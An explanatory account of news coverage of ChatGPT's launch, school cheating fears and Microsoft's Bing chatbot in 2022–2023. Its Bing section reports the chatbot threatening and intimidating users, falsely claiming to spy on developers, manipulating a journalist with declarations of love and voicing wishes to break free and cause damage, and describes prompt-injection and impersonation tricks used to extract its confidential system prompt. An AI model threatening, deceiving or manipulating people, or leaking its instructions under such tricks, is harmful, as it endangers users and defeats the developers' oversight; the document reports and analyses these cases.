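# The Guardian's coverage of ChatGPT's launch and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2022–2023

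## AI in the news before ChatGPT, and what ChatGPT was

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in conversation. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Over the following months the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, reported on the release, the rush of users, the fear that pupils would use it to cheat, and the erratic behaviour of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Researchers study the Guardian because it is free to read online and is among the most visited news sites in English. Its coverage also bears on the wider claim that such reporting moved AI risk into mainstream news.

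"AI risk" here means any harm that AI may cause, from fraud and cheating to catastrophe. Existential risk is the much narrower risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. A newspaper can write a great deal about AI risk while hardly mentioning existential risk.

This account is based on company documents, other outlets' reporting and studies that sampled the Guardian's coverage, rather than on the Guardian's articles themselves. This is a limitation because a count of headlines can show how often a newspaper warned of danger, but not what a writer argued later in an article or whether the writer presented sceptics' views fairly.

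On 14 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership with Guardian Media Group, the newspaper's publisher. The agreement lets ChatGPT show summaries and extracts of Guardian journalism with attribution, and the publisher said it would use OpenAI's business product in its own work. The Guardian is also paid, according to Press Gazette, which covers the news trade. The partnership came about two years after the coverage of ChatGPT's launch and of Bing, too late to have influenced it.

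### How a text predictor became ChatGPT

Underneath ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that can therefore write. Given the words so far, it works out which word or piece of a word is likely to follow, adds one, and repeats. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, worked this way. (The Guardian published an article by GPT-3 that September, from fragments that a human editor had picked, according to the encyclopedia entry *Automated journalism*.)

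A language model that has only learned to continue web pages may respond to a question with five more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI dealt with this problem in a model called InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers to users' requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly a contractor would rate an answer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The process used surprisingly little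 data, about 13,000 requests for the examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final step.

Contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which eases the worry about letting the same pool of people train a model and judge it.

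For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) applied the same method to conversations, using a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series. Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of dialogues, then ranked alternative replies. The technique was therefore already public when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The main changes were the conversational form and a free web page where anyone could try it.

None of this gives the model a way to check a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a later model, the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

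Language models produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, because text teaches some things better than others. A model learns spelling almost perfectly because the patterns turn up on every page, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model has still learned what a date looks like and where it goes in a sentence, so it produces a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on these errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

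The later training doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance, partly because the field's standard tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Human raters also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, and OpenAI admitted in its launch post that its trainers favoured longer answers that looked more thorough. The company had also found that making the model more cautious led it to decline questions it could have answered correctly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, though getting a model to act on them is a separate problem.

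Journalists could read about ChatGPT's errors in OpenAI's launch post, which warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Within about a week, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because its moderators could not keep up with the misleading ones, as *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reported at the time. A week before ChatGPT's launch, Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for writing scientific papers, which users had prompted to write about the supposed health benefits of eating ground glass.

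### How researchers measure news coverage

Researchers usually measure news coverage with content analysis, which means sorting a sample of news items into defined categories and counting them. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, did this by computer for 3,098 articles about AI from January 2010 to May 2021. The Guardian published 1,249 of them, more than any of the other three outlets (the New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo). Software grouped the articles by the words they shared. The researchers named the 14 resulting groups and used a list of signal phrases to find mentions of particular risks. Two researchers then sorted 210 of the articles by hand, and their main category matched the software's in 90% of cases. The numbers would be hard to trust without such a check, because a word count misses irony, quotation and most of an argument.

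Framing is how a report presents its subject, for example as a danger or as a useful tool. A story about ChatGPT in schools can open with a faked essay or with a pupil who finally understands fractions, and both stories can be accurate. One common framing in AI reporting is anthropomorphism, which means describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or wishes. Nguyen and Hekman cite a study by Bunz and Braghieri of four decades of reporting on medical AI, which found that anthropomorphism was well established long before ChatGPT. Nguyen and Hekman object that when reporters write "the AI decided", nobody asks who built the system or who is responsible for it.

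Agenda-setting theory holds that the amount of news coverage affects which issues the public thinks important. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, a study of British headlines from January to May 2023, trace the theory to work by McCombs and Shaw in 1972. Headlines alone cannot establish this causal claim. Researchers also need to know what the public thought, and when, because newspapers may follow their readers' interest as much as lead it. Roe and Perkins acknowledge this and name a comparison with opinion polls as the next step.

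### British coverage before November 2022

The main study of how British media covered AI before ChatGPT is Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). It examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets, a total of 760 articles by Roe and Perkins's count. The Guardian was one of the six, along with the Telegraph, the Daily Mail with Mail Online, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired, according to *Making Robots Public* (2019), Wolfson College's notice for a talk by Brennen.

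The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Its examples range from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Reporters often presented AI as the solution to public problems, from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best one.

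Roe and Perkins later cited the study for a different view, that British media had dwelt on sensational threats to the world at the expense of more urgent and realistic dangers. That is hard to reconcile with the study's own summary, which criticises coverage for amplifying the industry's self-interested claims. Nielsen, who co-wrote the study, also reads it differently from Roe and Perkins, describing coverage of AI in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* as led by industry and "generally positive, even uncritical". Nielsen does not deny that articles about killer robots exist, and The Guardian itself once quoted the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calling media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". But hype about what a product can do is also exaggeration, and on the 2018 evidence it was more common than exaggeration of AI's dangers.

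The dispute over the citation matters because it affects whether the warnings of 2023 were new. The evidence better supports the view that British newspapers had mostly been relaying product news, rather than predicting doom since 2018, so those warnings look like a real change of tone.

The 2018 study also found that right-leaning outlets gave more attention to economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones gave more to ethics, including discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. British readers place the Guardian on the left, according to the YouGov survey that Roe and Perkins use, so its coverage would probably emphasise ethics too. But the finding describes left-leaning outlets as a group and may not hold for the Guardian.

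Nguyen and Hekman scored the tone of each article by its vocabulary, with zero as neutral. The Guardian averaged −0.02 and the New York Times was slightly more negative at −0.15, while the two technology titles were positive, Wired at 0.08 and Gizmodo at 0.32. The Guardian's articles varied a lot in tone, so its near-neutral average could easily come from a mix of enthusiastic and gloomy pieces. Across the four outlets combined, the tone grew more critical over the decade.

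Harm from AI was already a common news subject by then. About 55% of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks that the researchers searched for: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. Bias came up most often. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. These figures contradict the strong claim that mainstream news didn't cover AI risk before ChatGPT, if "AI risk" is meant broadly. They don't show whether the news covered existential risk, because extinction was not among the four risks.

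Coverage of AI in the same four outlets nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then declined. Nguyen and Hekman thought the decline might be the end of a hype cycle. Their data stop in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was launched.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that need no subscription, including the Guardian. Most of the earlier research they review had found positive framing overall, with a slight drift towards the negative. In their own data for the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, 37.7% of articles about AI contained some language of danger, such as talk of risk, weapons, crime or deception. Two people read 200 sentences containing such language from before the launch, and one judged AI to be the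 source of the danger in only 35% of them, the other in 31%. The remaining sentences either described AI as helping against the danger or did not clearly blame it for anything.

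## The launch, the rush of users and the alarm over cheating, November 2022 to January 2023

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022 and offered users the chance to win up to $500 in credits for reporting the chatbot's faults. Few at the company expected it to be a sensation. According to an account posted a year later by Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, many employees who weren't directly involved didn't notice the launch. Some who did notice bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

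OpenAI's president soon tweeted that the tool had reached a million users within five days. Fortune (2023) also gives five days, while the World Economic Forum's *Explained*, an introduction to ChatGPT from around the time of the launch, gives three. Five is the safer figure because it comes from someone with access to the company's records. The million includes everyone who logged in to try the free website, whether or not they came back.

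### Where the figure of 100 million users came from

At the start of February 2023, Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly active users in January, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS had produced the estimate using data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, and they put average daily visitors in January at about 13 million. The technology site Gizmodo relayed UBS figures for December of about 57 million monthly users and six million a day.

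Other estimates were much lower. Capsule, a New Zealand publication, repeated a New York Times report that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, less than a third of the UBS total, and roughly five million visits a day two months after its release. Timing may explain part of the gap, since five million visits a day is close to the UBS figure for December. The method probably matters too, because an outside firm can't easily tell whether a phone and a laptop belong to the same person. Even 30 million users would have been extraordinary, since Instagram, according to the same report, took nearly a year to reach its first 10 million. ChatGPT's rapid growth is therefore well established, though the famous UBS total is only an estimate.

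OpenAI's own later figures count weekly users. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records those that chief executive Sam Altman gave on stage: 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. By 29 September 2026 the total was 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), though the company's phrase, "our collective 1.2B weekly users", may include users of products other than ChatGPT. Comparing 1.2 billion with UBS's monthly estimate would understate the growth since January 2023, because someone who visits once a month counts in every monthly total but in only some weekly ones. A fairer comparison, with Altman's weekly figure for 2023, gives a twelvefold rise in about three years.

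### How others described the Guardian's launch coverage

The Guardian reported on ChatGPT within days of its launch. On 4 December 2022 it published Alex Hern's "AI bot ChatGPT stuns academics with essay-writing skills and usability", and the next day Samantha Lock's "What is AI chatbot phenomenon ChatGPT and could it replace humans?"

Lock's headline later appeared in Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, in which the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, reviewed six months of coverage. The linguist Noam Chomsky had complained of "hyperbolic headlines", and the Tow Center gave six examples without naming the outlets. The reference list of *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) confirms that Lock's headline was the Guardian's.

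Lock's headline is mild compared with others on the list. One described ChatGPT as a "scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you", and another was about AI killing humans. Lock's is a question, and the answer to a question above an explanatory article can easily be "no" or "not yet". Still, someone who read only the headline would have been introduced to ChatGPT as a possible replacement for people, which is the Tow Center's complaint.

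The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, highlighted a stronger claim, saying the Guardian's launch report had warned that journalists, university professors and programmers "could all be out of a job" before long. The Forum took this to mean that the newspaper thought it "highly possible" for a bot to write articles like the Forum's own. That reading overstates "could", which expresses only a possibility. Four years later all three professions still exist, so the line has not held up as a forecast of their disappearance, though it may have been more accurate as a warning that their work would change.

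The Forum's article has a different weakness. It introduced ChatGPT as a tool that "will admit its mistakes", wording close to that of OpenAI's launch post. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the Tow Center that coverage of the technology tends to follow what companies say it will do. Brennen and Nielsen had made much the same criticism of British reporting in 2018. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Tow Center that coverage of a new technology splits into predictions of apocalypse and utopia before it settles down. The Guardian's two early headlines don't clearly belong to either group. "Stuns academics" is admiring, but academics had an obvious reason to worry about a free program that writes good essays.

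### New York's block and Australia's exams

New York City runs the largest school system in the United States. Its education department blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 after schools asked it to, according to Government Technology, and the block became national news in January. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, the department's spokesperson cited harm to pupils' learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of what the chatbot wrote. The statement did not mention cheating. Teachers' fears of cheating were part of the background, though, and by May Education Week (2023) was giving cheating as the department's reason.

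The measure was less strict than the usual word for it, "ban", suggests. It covered only the department's own devices and networks, so a pupil with a phone could still use ChatGPT. Schools could also ask for access, as they could for other sites on the department's restricted list, including YouTube, Netflix and Roblox.

Other large districts, including Los Angeles, also blocked the site. But in February, City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reported that New York's officials were already reconsidering their ban and looking for suitable "guardrails". David Banks, the head of the school system, dropped the ban in May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that the initial caution was justified, but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. By his count, the restriction had led to more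 than 1,000 news articles since January. In October, Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023) reported that the district was setting up a policy lab to guide its use of AI.

Australian universities focused their response on exams rather than access to websites. Members of the Group of Eight, an association that includes the universities of Sydney and Melbourne, said they were moving away from online exams and would monitor remote students digitally, according to The Daily Aus' *Could artificial intelligence allow students to cheat in exams?*. Insider Guides' *Australian Universities Crack Down on AI Plagiarism* took its account from the Guardian, which had interviewed or quoted the group's deputy chief executive, Matthew Brown. He listed measures for 2023 that included supervised exams, more tests on paper, redesigned assignments, staff training and teaching students about AI. Gulf News' *AI, do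 my homework! How ChatGPT pitted teachers against tech* described alarm among educators as having reached "fever pitch".

### The case against policing

Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that New York's block on ChatGPT was counterproductive, and compared the alarm with earlier fears about Google. Stevens blamed the way schools mark, arguing that a program that can earn points is a threat if pupils work for points on a fixed marking scheme. Stevens wanted teachers to set questions worth exploring, and suggested that a class could even take ChatGPT's answer as a first attempt and work out together how to improve it.

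MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is going to change education, not destroy it* (2023) added the practical objection that bans were futile, because chatbots would keep getting better and their essays harder to detect. Some university teachers wanted to make the tool part of the assignment. One suggestion in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT forcing 'fruitful conversations' about assessment* was that students could write with AI and then criticise the result, or attach the AI's drafts as an appendix. Professor Steel expected that every answer would soon look polished, and that markers would have to judge whether the ideas were sound.

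These arguments are strong against blocking a website, because the pupils most inclined to cheat could use their own phones, but much weaker against supervised exams. Supervision keeps students from using a chatbot during the exam, and a university that certifies nurses or engineers needs to know what its graduates can do unaided. Imaginative essay questions make for better teaching, but they don't establish who wrote the answers.

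Supervision also has drawbacks. Researchers writing for Deakin University in 2025 pointed out that oral exams may be better at confirming what a student has learned but can disadvantage people who are speaking a second language. They concluded that every option involves trade-offs and that universities should stop looking for a perfect fix.

The welcome for ChatGPT in universities also deserves some suspicion. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) examined how an online community of educators promoted AI in courses between November 2022 and May 2023. It argues that talk about educators helped make ChatGPT look useful and credible, and that optimists therefore contributed to the hype too.

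### What the news about universities contained

The best evidence on how the press covered ChatGPT in universities comes from Sullivan, Kelly and McLaughlan's *ChatGPT in higher education* (2023). In February 2023 they searched news databases and leading newspapers in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. After removing duplicates and articles about schools, they had 100 articles. They sorted the contents by theme and recorded who was quoted.

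Cheating and related worries appeared in 87 of the articles (the paper also gives 88), and so did ways to discourage students from using ChatGPT. Only 58 discussed how it might be useful in teaching. But the articles were chosen partly because they discussed ChatGPT in relation to academic integrity, the universities' term for honesty in academic work, so they were bound to contain a lot about cheating.

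Only twenty articles described a particular student caught using ChatGPT, and reporters usually put the story at the top to draw readers in. Most of the coverage was therefore about cheating that might happen. That was reasonable in the first ten weeks of a new technology, when many students were on holiday, but readers could easily have concluded that universities had already found cheating on a large scale.

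The press coverage was mixed in tone. Software that scored the language found 1,034 negative passages and 912 positive ones, and every article had some of each. Eighteen articles mentioned institutions or departments that had banned ChatGPT and 10 mentioned ones that allowed it, but more articles, 22, mentioned universities that had not decided. University staff spoke in 79 articles. Students, the people suspected of cheating, spoke in only 30, not many more than the 22 that included ChatGPT's output or a statement from OpenAI.

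Sullivan and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 articles came from the Guardian, but they cite two, both from January 2023. Caitlin Cassidy's report of 17 January had a headline about a lecturer who detected "bot-use in one fifth of assessments". Sally Weale's report, from a few days earlier, was about British lecturers reviewing their assessments. The researchers quote it for the views that a wholesale return to exams "was not the answer" and that banning AI was "neither feasible nor advisable". Two articles can't establish the balance of the Guardian's coverage, but they show that the newspaper published the case against a crackdown as well as the alarm over cheating.

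The study's introduction alters the claim in Cassidy's headline, changing the one lecturer to "some academics" and a fifth of assessments to "up to one-fifth of students". The same paragraph cites a survey by the website Intelligent as finding that over a third of students were using ChatGPT for written assessments, though the survey's title, in the reference list, says "nearly 1/3". An American student newspaper in the sample reported that Australian universities "have returned to pen-and-paper examinations", but Brown had described greater use of pen and paper as one measure among several. Each change is small, but all of them make the threat or the response look bigger. Academics made two of them in a peer-reviewed journal, so headline writers were not the only source of exaggeration.

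### Whether cheating rose

A year after the launch, *ChatGPT was tipped to cause widespread cheating. Here's what students say happened* (2023), a report from Australia, looked back at predictions of widespread cheating in schools. It concluded that "the expected wave never broke", or that if it did, it was hard to detect. Many teachers strongly suspected their students of cheating but couldn't be sure.

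The second half of that verdict considerably weakens the first, because if teachers can't reliably recognise a chatbot's work, we would expect few proven cases whether cheating was rare or rampant. Detection software didn't settle the matter either. About half of the articles that Sullivan and colleagues read discussed ways of detecting AI writing, and some people quoted in them called the technology inaccurate or easy to defeat.

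Asking students directly avoids the detection problem but relies on their honesty. In the Intelligent survey of January 2023, three-quarters of the students who used ChatGPT for written assessments said they thought doing so was cheating. This is the strongest early support for the alarm, because the students themselves considered it misconduct. But the survey has no baseline from before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether cheating increased. Students bought essays and copied from one another before November 2022, and some universities told reporters that their existing rules on paying others to do one's work already covered AI. A student who switches from a hired essay-writer to a free chatbot doesn't add to the total amount of cheating.

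Finding out whether cheating has risen would require asking comparable students the same questions before and after the launch. News stories usually report figures on use instead. The Conversation (2023) published a small survey of 154 students and 89 academics in Australia, and reported that more students were using AI as the year went on. In Britain, the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 92% of undergraduates used generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), up from 66% in 2024. The 92% includes students who use the tools in very different ways. A 2025 feature from Goldsmiths, part of the University of London, reported the institute's figures and said that many students get help with dense academic reading or with simplifying complicated passages, while some paste in the whole assignment and submit the output with minor edits.

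The rules also differ between classrooms. Fortune (2025) interviewed an American pupil whose English teacher had taught the class to upload study guides to ChatGPT, have it quiz them and ask it to explain their mistakes. The following year, the pupil's teachers had strict "No AI" policies. Revising the same way would then have broken the rules, so a survey of rule-breaking would record a rise in misconduct even if the pupil's habits had not changed.

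People correctly predicted in early 2023 that large numbers of students would use chatbots, and the Guardian had good reason to report the worry early. The further prediction of an epidemic of cheating remains unproven on this evidence, and a figure like 92% can't prove it.

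## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the reports of its behaviour, February 2023

Microsoft (2023) announced on 7 February that it was adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and called it an "AI copilot for the web". Chief executive Satya Nadella told an audience at the company's headquarters that "a race starts today", according to GeekWire's *Microsoft reveals new search engine and browser with AI copilot*. The main rival was Google. The chatbot used a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT (GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March), and it could search the web and write its replies from the results. At first only journalists, other testers and people from a waiting list could use it.

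Some of the answers in Microsoft's launch demonstration were wrong. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) described how Dmitri Brereton checked them and found invented figures in a comparison of the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon. The chatbot had put Lululemon's diluted earnings per share at $1.65, when the real figure was $2.00. Willison also repeated a complaint that the chatbot had described a cordless vacuum cleaner as having a cord, but apologised to Bing after learning that a corded version existed.

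### The hidden instructions

On 8 February Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that Microsoft gave it before a user's first message. OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) identifies the technique as prompt injection, in which someone writes text that the model treats as a new instruction. This can work because the model receives the developer's rules and the user's message as one continuous text, with nothing that reliably marks which part has authority. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the prompt by posing as an OpenAI developer and asking for "the full Sydney document".

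Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, and one of the rules was not to disclose that name. According to other rules, replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", the model's own knowledge stopped sometime in 2021, and the rules were "confidential and permanent".

Microsoft soon confirmed to the technology site The Verge that the instructions, which the chatbot was supposed to keep secret, were genuine. Willison considered whether the chatbot had invented them, as it had invented earnings figures, but several people had extracted practically the same text by different methods.

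### The wrong year and the threats

On 12 February a Reddit user asked the chatbot where the new Avatar film was showing. It replied that the film was not showing yet because it would come out on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, the chatbot correctly gave it as 12 February 2023, but then changed the year to 2022, which was consistent with its first answer. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, complained that the user was wasting its time, and finally demanded an apology. One line from the exchange, "I have been a good Bing", became a joke across the internet.

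Von Hagen's exchange was more sinister. He asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. It searched the web, found his posts about the leaked instructions and called him a potential threat. It wrote that its rules were more important, but that "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Von Hagen's question had set up the choice between rules and harm, but the chatbot should ideally have put not harming him first.

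*Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such cases, reports that after a user tweeted about trying to extract the chatbot's instructions, it warned him that it could expose his personal information and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. It compared Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). The chatbot also claimed to have watched its developers through their webcams, a claim that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Google DeepMind, lists as false.

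Many of these cases reached the public as screenshots, which are easy to fake. Willison at first found the Avatar exchange too strange to be real, but became fairly sure it was genuine because it matched so many others. So the chatbot very probably wrote the threats, but that doesn't mean it could carry them out. Its instructions described its action as "limited to the chat box".

### Kevin Roose's two hours

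The Guardian was one of many newspapers that covered the Bing story, but the transcript that made it famous came from Kevin Roose, the New York Times's technology columnist. Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours on the night of 14 February, and his paper published the transcript two days later. It also ran the story on its front page.

Roose explained in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) that he had seen other people's screenshots and wanted to test the chatbot's boundaries. He asked it which abilities it wished it had. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the part of a person that contains their hidden desires, and asked the chatbot about its own.

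The chatbot first gave a dull answer, writing "I'm just a chat mode" and adding that it didn't think it had anything to repress. Pirate Wires, an American technology publication, quotes this answer to criticise Roose. The famous statements came later and were hypothetical. Fox News reported the chatbot's reply that if it did have a shadow self, it would be tired of being confined to chat mode. The chatbot then expressed wishes to be free, powerful and alive, which *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) sets out in order, and listed destructive acts such as hacking websites and deleting data.

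Fox News dropped the "if" elsewhere in the same article, describing the chatbot as "expressing a desire to steal nuclear codes". A reader who saw only that phrase would not have known that Roose had asked what the chatbot's dark side would want if it had one.

Roose's questions do not account for all of the chatbot's behaviour, though. In the last third of the conversation, without being asked, it declared its love for him, told him that he was not happily married, and returned to the subject when he tried to talk about something else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes the declaration of love as coming after Roose had prompted the chatbot to act as its shadow self. That order is correct, but the description omits several steps in between.

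### How a conversation can pull a model into a role

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) provides the missing steps through a close reading of the transcript. The chatbot began in formal language and referred to itself as software. Roose asked how it felt about its rules and what ability it would like to have. After four questions of this kind, its replies became emotional and almost childlike. It wrote that it would like to see the northern lights and wondered how they would make it feel.

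Later Roose asked the chatbot who had trained it. It named Alice, Bob and Carol, the names that textbooks use for imaginary people in examples. Roose asked for their surnames, got them, and remarked that he couldn't find these people on the companies' websites. His remark introduced suspicion into the conversation, and the chatbot replied that its trainers hid their real identities and didn't want it to know too much. Roose suggested that they were probably afraid it would become too powerful and betray them. The chatbot agreed and listed ways it could harm people. Eventually it asked whether he trusted and liked it. He wrote that he did, and it replied that it was Sydney and was in love with him.

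This is roughly what one would expect from a program that predicts how a text will continue. The model bases each reply on a single text containing the system prompt, any search results, the user's messages and its own previous replies. Emotional writing is usually followed by more emotional writing, so an emotional sentence in one reply makes the next reply more likely to be emotional too. If the user then asks about feelings, the effect grows stronger. After an hour, the text reads like a scene between a journalist and a troubled machine, and the most likely next line is one that a troubled machine would speak. Human authors have written many such lines, and Roine and colleagues trace the story of the rebellious robot back to novels and plays of 1872 and 1921.

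The system prompt is still at the top of the text, but it has more and more competition. The instructions that von Hagen obtained run to fewer than a thousand words, while Roose's conversation ran to about 10,000. (Length alone doesn't determine how much weight a model gives to a passage, so this is only a rough guide.)

On this account, the shadow-self question was especially effective because it supplied a complete character, one that has secret desires, resents its confinement and would do harm if released. Roose only had to ask what that character would say.

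Near the end of the exchange, Roose asked the chatbot to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake, and it immediately returned to its professional style. This supports the explanation, because a change in the user's text changed the role. The return may not have lasted, though, since Roose told The Ringer that the declarations of love went on until he gave up and ended the chat.

Roine and colleagues used the methods of literary criticism and worked only from the transcript. The transcript records the order of questions and replies, but showing that a particular question caused a particular turn would require running the conversation many times with and without that question.

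### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on length

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported on the first seven days of testing. Users had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. But Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company gave two reasons: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone in which people addressed it. It added that most people wouldn't run into the tone problem, since it took a lot of prompting.

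On 17 February, in a second post, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 a day, with a turn being one question and its reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text so that the model could no longer draw on it. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Later that month, when someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney, the chatbot replied that it preferred not to continue.

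Both explanations fit Roose's conversation well but the other cases less well. Von Hagen's threatening reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the system prompt reserved for the beginning of a conversation. It was therefore probably the first reply of the session, which a five-turn limit would not have prevented. The web search is a more likely cause, because it had just given the model his posts about the leaked rules.

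The Avatar user, meanwhile, stayed patient and at one point protested good intentions, so the model was hardly reflecting a hostile tone. A more likely cause is the chatbot's own first mistake. Its knowledge stopped in 2021, and it may have found old web pages that announced the film for December 2022. Once it had written that the film was not out yet, that answer was part of the text, and the chatbot defended it in each later reply. This is an inference from the exchange, as Microsoft never published an analysis of it.

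Willison had a different theory, which he offered as conjecture. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human rankings of its answers, and since late November the chatbot had produced nothing like Bing's outbursts. Willison suggested that Microsoft might have skipped this training and relied on written instructions instead. If so, the instruction to be "entertaining and engaging" could explain much of Bing's behaviour. The theory would account for the difference between two chatbots from related models, but it remains a conjecture because its only support is the existence of the Sydney document, and a company can easily use both methods.

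Users complained on social media about the shorter chats, and Microsoft soon began to relax the limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported an increase to six turns per session and 60 a day. The limits rose to 15 and 150 in March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, and to 30 and 300 in June.

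### The complaint from November

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he was glad the conversation was happening in the open, and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is a reasonable defence of a limited preview, but a weaker one if users had discovered the problem three months earlier.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023) reported the exchange for Fortune in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. The chatbot's replies became insulting after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot allegedly replied that this was useless and nobody would listen. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping firm Nomic, found the post in February and said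 Microsoft's service representative seemed to have no idea what was going on.

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble those of February. Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, with earlier models, and had used what it learned in developing the new Bing. It did not comment on Gupta's exchange.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accepted the post as genuine and asked whether Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and "powered through" anyway. One forum complaint can't establish that, because a large company can receive a warning without anyone in charge reading it. But missing the warning would also have been a serious failure, particularly at Microsoft, which in 2016 had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, soon after its debut because it was posting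 racist and sexist messages.

### Whether reporters mistook text for wishes

Critics of the coverage thought journalists had been fooled by a text generator. In Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt complained of journalists "anthropomorphizing AI chatbots" and cited the front-page headline "Attack of the psycho chatbot" in the Daily Star, a British tabloid. Weiss-Blatt saw an odd alliance between people who exaggerate what AI can do and people who use those exaggerations to frighten the public.

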